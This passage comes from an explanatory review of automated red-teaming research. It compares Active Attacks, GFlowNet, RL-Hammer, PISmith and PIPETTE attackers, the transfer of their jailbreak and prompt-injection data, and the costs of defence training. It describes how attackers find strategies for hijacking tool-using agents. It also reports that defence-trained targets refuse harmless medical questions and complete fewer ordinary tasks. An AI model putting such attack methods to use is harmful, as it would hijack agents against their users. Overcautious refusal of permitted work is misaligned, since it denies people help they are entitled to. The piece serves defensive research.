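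The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is small. If each of the three runs tested 1,024 attacks, 0.07% is about two successes, and one fewer would have doubled the ratio. The same calculation gives about 40 for the Gemma target and 120 for Mistral. The ratio is undefined for the Llama target because the denominator is zero.

The percentages support a more modest claim. After training on plain GFlowNet data, 24% to 31% of the new method's attacks still worked, depending on the target, while training on the new method's data stopped at least 99% of the GFlowNet attacks. The 24% to 31% range is uncertain because the standard deviation across runs reached 37 percentage points on Gemma.

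### Transfer to other targets

Attacks are more valuable if developers can reuse them to protect models that the attacker never queried. Yun and colleagues took the attacks found against the smallest Qwen target and used them to train nine other models. The table gives average defence rates in per cent:

| Model trained on the attacks | Untrained attacker shown examples | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty | GFlowNet | GFlowNet with Active Attacks |
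|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.97 | 66.50 | 67.87 | 64.65 | 97.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.37 | 71.78 | 73.05 | 61.91 | 97.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.08 | 69.63 | 68.16 | 71.00 | 97.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.27 | 45.21 | 46.78 | 56.15 | 98.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.45 | 70.70 | 85.64 | 99.71 | 99.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.78 | 66.60 | 64.26 | 70.51 | 99.28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.57 | 83.40 | 83.11 | 85.84 | 98.31 |
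| Gemma-3-12B | 88.38 | 89.65 | 89.55 | 91.02 | 99.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.87 | 90.92 | 90.82 | 88.67 | 99.35 |

Plain GFlowNet data did not consistently transfer better than on-policy data. It gave more protection than both on-policy sets on six models and less than both on three. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, where it did unusually well, its average is 73.7%, compared with 73.0% for each on-policy set. Most of the GFlowNet and on-policy figures have standard deviations of about 10 points or more, so differences on individual models are weak evidence.

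On four of the nine models, all three sets gave less protection than messages from an untrained attacker, even though nearly all of those messages fail as attacks. Yun and colleagues give no defence rates for the nine models before training, so some of the sets may not have helped at all. Only the data from Active Attacks transferred reliably, with every average above 97% and a standard deviation of at most 2 points.

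This data mainly covers a range of topics. The attacker writes at most 20 tokens, and the printed examples are short, direct questions that fall into six of the judge's eleven categories of harm. Attacks this short leave little room for a strategy, and the experiment did not test the trained targets on longer jailbreaks. The same classifier also rewarded the attacker and scored the final tests, so the targets may have learned to avoid whatever that classifier flags.

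One attack that the classifier counted as successful asks for the standard treatment for tetanus. A target trained on such data may learn to refuse reasonable medical questions. Yun and colleagues tested one trained target on six general benchmarks, including school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and its scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. None of these benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

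### More successful attacks, weaker protection

An agent that reads emails and web pages has to ignore hidden instructions and still finish the user's task, so refusing is not a sufficient defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the attacker that succeeds more often in this setting also supplies better training data. It compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, the GRPO attacker that uses an entropy bonus and gives extra weight to rare successes.

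Both attackers trained on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and the researchers kept every attack that worked at any point in the run. They then used each attacker's collection to train copies of two targets, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two forms of defence training. In supervised training, the target learned to act as it would without the attack. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward of 1 when it finished the user's task without pursuing the attacker's goal.

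The tests used 40 task pairs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, and three attack methods that were absent from the training data. ChatInject uses fixed attacks that imitate the formatting of chat messages. The other two, TAP and Genetic, are search programs that rewrite an attack up to about 250 times per task. The *worst-case* success rate is the highest of the three. The last column of this table gives the results for PIPETTE's own attacker:

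| Target and defence training | RL-Hammer data | PISmith data | PIPETTE data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith compromised 68.75% of the training tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer compromised 33.39% and collected 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the target's worst-case attack success rate was 20 points higher than after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's attacks also gave weaker protection in both Llama settings, but slightly better protection with supervised training on Qwen3-4B.

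The exception to the pattern is a difference of one task out of 40, and the two Llama results are differences of one and two tasks. Only the first row shows a large gap, which Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, restates as 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap would be about −1 to 41 percentage points. But they aren't independent, because the 40 tasks share only 17 attacker's goals, and all ten tasks from one of the four suites have the same goal. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that more successes mean better training data, but only weak evidence that PISmith's data is worse than RL-Hammer's.

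The researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the percentages would probably be lower on a random sample of tasks.

### The strategy dictionary

He et al. suspected that both attackers kept applying a few strategies to more and more tasks. To check, they built a dictionary of strategies from the successful attacks. A small language model reads each attack and records one or more strategies, each with a name, the words that carry it out, and an explanation that leaves out the particular task. For an attack on the refund bot, the explanation might be that the message invents an earlier approval by someone in charge. It omits names, order numbers and sums of money so that they don't affect the comparison.

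An encoder turns each explanation into an embedding, and these embeddings form the columns of a matrix X. The program then looks for a dictionary D with 32 columns, called *strategy primitives*, and a matrix of weights Γ that minimise

½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ |Γ_kj|

The first term is small when weighted sums of the primitives closely reproduce the explanations. The second term makes each explanation use only a few primitives. A message that claims approval and threatens legal action can then have large weights on two primitives, whereas it would get only one label from a list. A language model describes each primitive using the records that contribute most to it, and the program merges primitives with nearly identical descriptions.

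The *explainability score* (ES) measures how well the dictionary accounts for a new attack. The program expresses the attack's explanation as a sparse combination of primitives and shows the five with the largest weights to a second language model, the grader. The grader rates how fully these five primitives explain the attack on a scale from 1 to 5, and the program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. A rewording of a known strategy should score near 1 and a new strategy near 0.

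Under the grader's instructions, an attack can count as new even when the dictionary covers more than half of it. For example, an attack might have a polite opening and two essential parts, a claim of approval and a legal threat. Essential parts count double, so a dictionary that lacks only the legal threat covers 3/5 of the attack. That coverage earns a rating of 2, but the missing essential part lowers it to 1, which gives the attack an ES of 0.

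### The plateau in coverage

If an attacker keeps discovering strategies, a dictionary built from all its successes so far should explain unseen attacks increasingly well. He et al. rebuilt each attacker's dictionary after every 25 updates and measured its average ES on ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 with Qwen3-4B as the target and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted down after the first 50 updates. The researchers call this strategy-level mode collapse, because the attackers kept succeeding without covering more of the unseen attacks. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 with Qwen3-4B and 0.77 with Llama-3.1-8B.

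The downward drift is a flaw in the measure, because adding attacks to a collection can't remove a strategy from it. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies dominate the fit of the dictionary, which would leave fewer of its 32 primitives for rare ones. A low ES can therefore mean that an attacker found a strategy but repeated another one far more often. The score also depends on two language models, and nobody has checked the grader against human labels. ChatInject is only one family of attacks, and an attacker could find many strategies unrelated to it.

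The success rates on the 40 tasks don't have this weakness, because AgentDojo's own programs check whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. These rates are therefore the better evidence that PIPETTE's attacks cover more.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE turns the score into a reward for its attacker:

r_cov = success × (1 − ES)

Here success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 otherwise, so a new strategy that fails earns nothing. The program computes a separate GRPO advantage for success and for coverage, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5. (A third, smaller reward checks the output format.)

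Suppose the attacker writes six messages to the refund bot. Three claims of approval succeed with an ES of 1, one invented legal duty succeeds with an ES of 0, and two messages fail:

| Message | Advantage for success | Advantage for coverage | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed approval (three) | +0.71 | −0.45 | +0.48 |
| Invented legal duty (one) | +0.71 | +2.24 | +1.83 |
| Failed message (two) | −1.41 | −0.45 | −1.64 |

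Plain GRPO would give all four successes the same weight. Here the single legal duty outweighs the three claims of approval together.

Like any fixed comparison set, a fixed dictionary would keep rewarding the attacker for repeating one new strategy, and a dictionary built only from recent attacks would let the attacker return to strategies it had dropped. PIPETTE therefore rebuilds the dictionary every 25 updates from all the records it has kept, plus new records with an ES below 0.5. This threshold filters out repeated strategies so that they don't crowd out rare ones when the dictionary is fitted. It applies only to the dictionary, so the target still trains on every successful attack, including repeats. The attacker can also still get rewarded for repeating a new strategy until the next rebuild.

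### How much of the gain comes from the coverage reward

Training the target on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings, but PIPETTE's attacker differed from the others in more than its reward. In each update, RL-Hammer generated 128 attacks and PISmith 64, both across four task pairs, while PIPETTE generated 72 across twelve. Over 250 updates, PIPETTE's total was about 18,000 attacks, close to PISmith's 16,000 and well below RL-Hammer's 32,000. However, training on three times as many task pairs per update could by itself have made PIPETTE's attacks more varied. Its attacker also learned its output format from simple hand-written attacks, and may have picked up some early strategies from them.

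*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers trained the RL-Hammer attacker with and without a similar dictionary reward and used the attacks from each 50-update phase to train a fresh copy of the target. From the first phase to the last, ChatInject's success rate against these copies rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. These trends favour the reward, but the final rates differ by only five percentage points, and the lowest rate with the reward, 20%, only matched the first-phase rate without it.

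That paper also shows that training on repetitive attacks can protect a target unevenly. When He and colleagues added RL-Hammer's attacks, which mostly followed two templates, to a training set of hand-written ones, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks against the trained target fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family, InjecAgent, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### What the defence training costs

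A target can also become harder to hijack by doing less. He and colleagues measured the share of 97 ordinary tasks, with no attack present, that each trained target completed:

| Target and defence training | Before training | RL-Hammer data | PISmith data | PIPETTE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 61.9% | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
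| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 40.2% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 40.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

Supervised training gave lower attack success than reinforcement learning for every target and data set, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness more. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's data more than halved the Llama target's ability to complete tasks, so attacks on it failed partly because it seldom completed any task.

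The loss of usefulness also complicates the comparison between RL-Hammer and PISmith. In the setting with the 20-point gap, the target trained on RL-Hammer's data completed 53 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the one trained on PISmith's data, so some of RL-Hammer's apparent advantage may come from its target giving up more often. PIPETTE's data doesn't have this problem, since the targets trained on it had the lowest attack success in all four rows and completed the most ordinary tasks in three. In the remaining row, the target completed one task fewer than the one trained on PISmith's data.

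PIPETTE's complete method also changes the defence training. Before each action, the target reasons about whether the text it has just read contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's task. An additional reward favours tokens that the target would be more likely to write if told to ignore the hidden instruction than if told to follow it. On 420 AgentDojo task pairs, reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks without these additions cut ChatInject's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 3.6%. The additions lowered it to 1.4% and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.8% to 64.9%. Most of the protection against this attack therefore came from the simpler training, and the additions mainly restored the target's ability to complete ordinary tasks.

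With the complete method, the two search programs succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against three targets of 8 to 27 billion parameters. They might succeed on more with a larger search budget, since the program that rewrote the attacks used a model of only 4 billion parameters. PIPETTE also makes a single pass and never runs its attacker against the retrained target, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after retraining. Active Attacks can find some of these because it keeps attacking the target as the target changes.

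### Better coverage from an on-policy attacker

PIPETTE trains its attacker entirely on-policy, using GRPO with an entropy bonus like PISmith's. The dictionary affects only the reward for new attacks, as the history of past attacks does in a novelty reward. Better coverage therefore doesn't require a replay buffer or a GFlowNet loss.

A buffer might still help PIPETTE's attacker relearn a strategy it had dropped, but nobody has tested the combination. The stored success rewards would stay valid while the target was frozen. The coverage rewards would go out of date at every rebuild, because a strategy that was new when the attacker found it would soon be in the dictionary. Updating the coverage rewards would take more calls to the grader but no new queries to the target.
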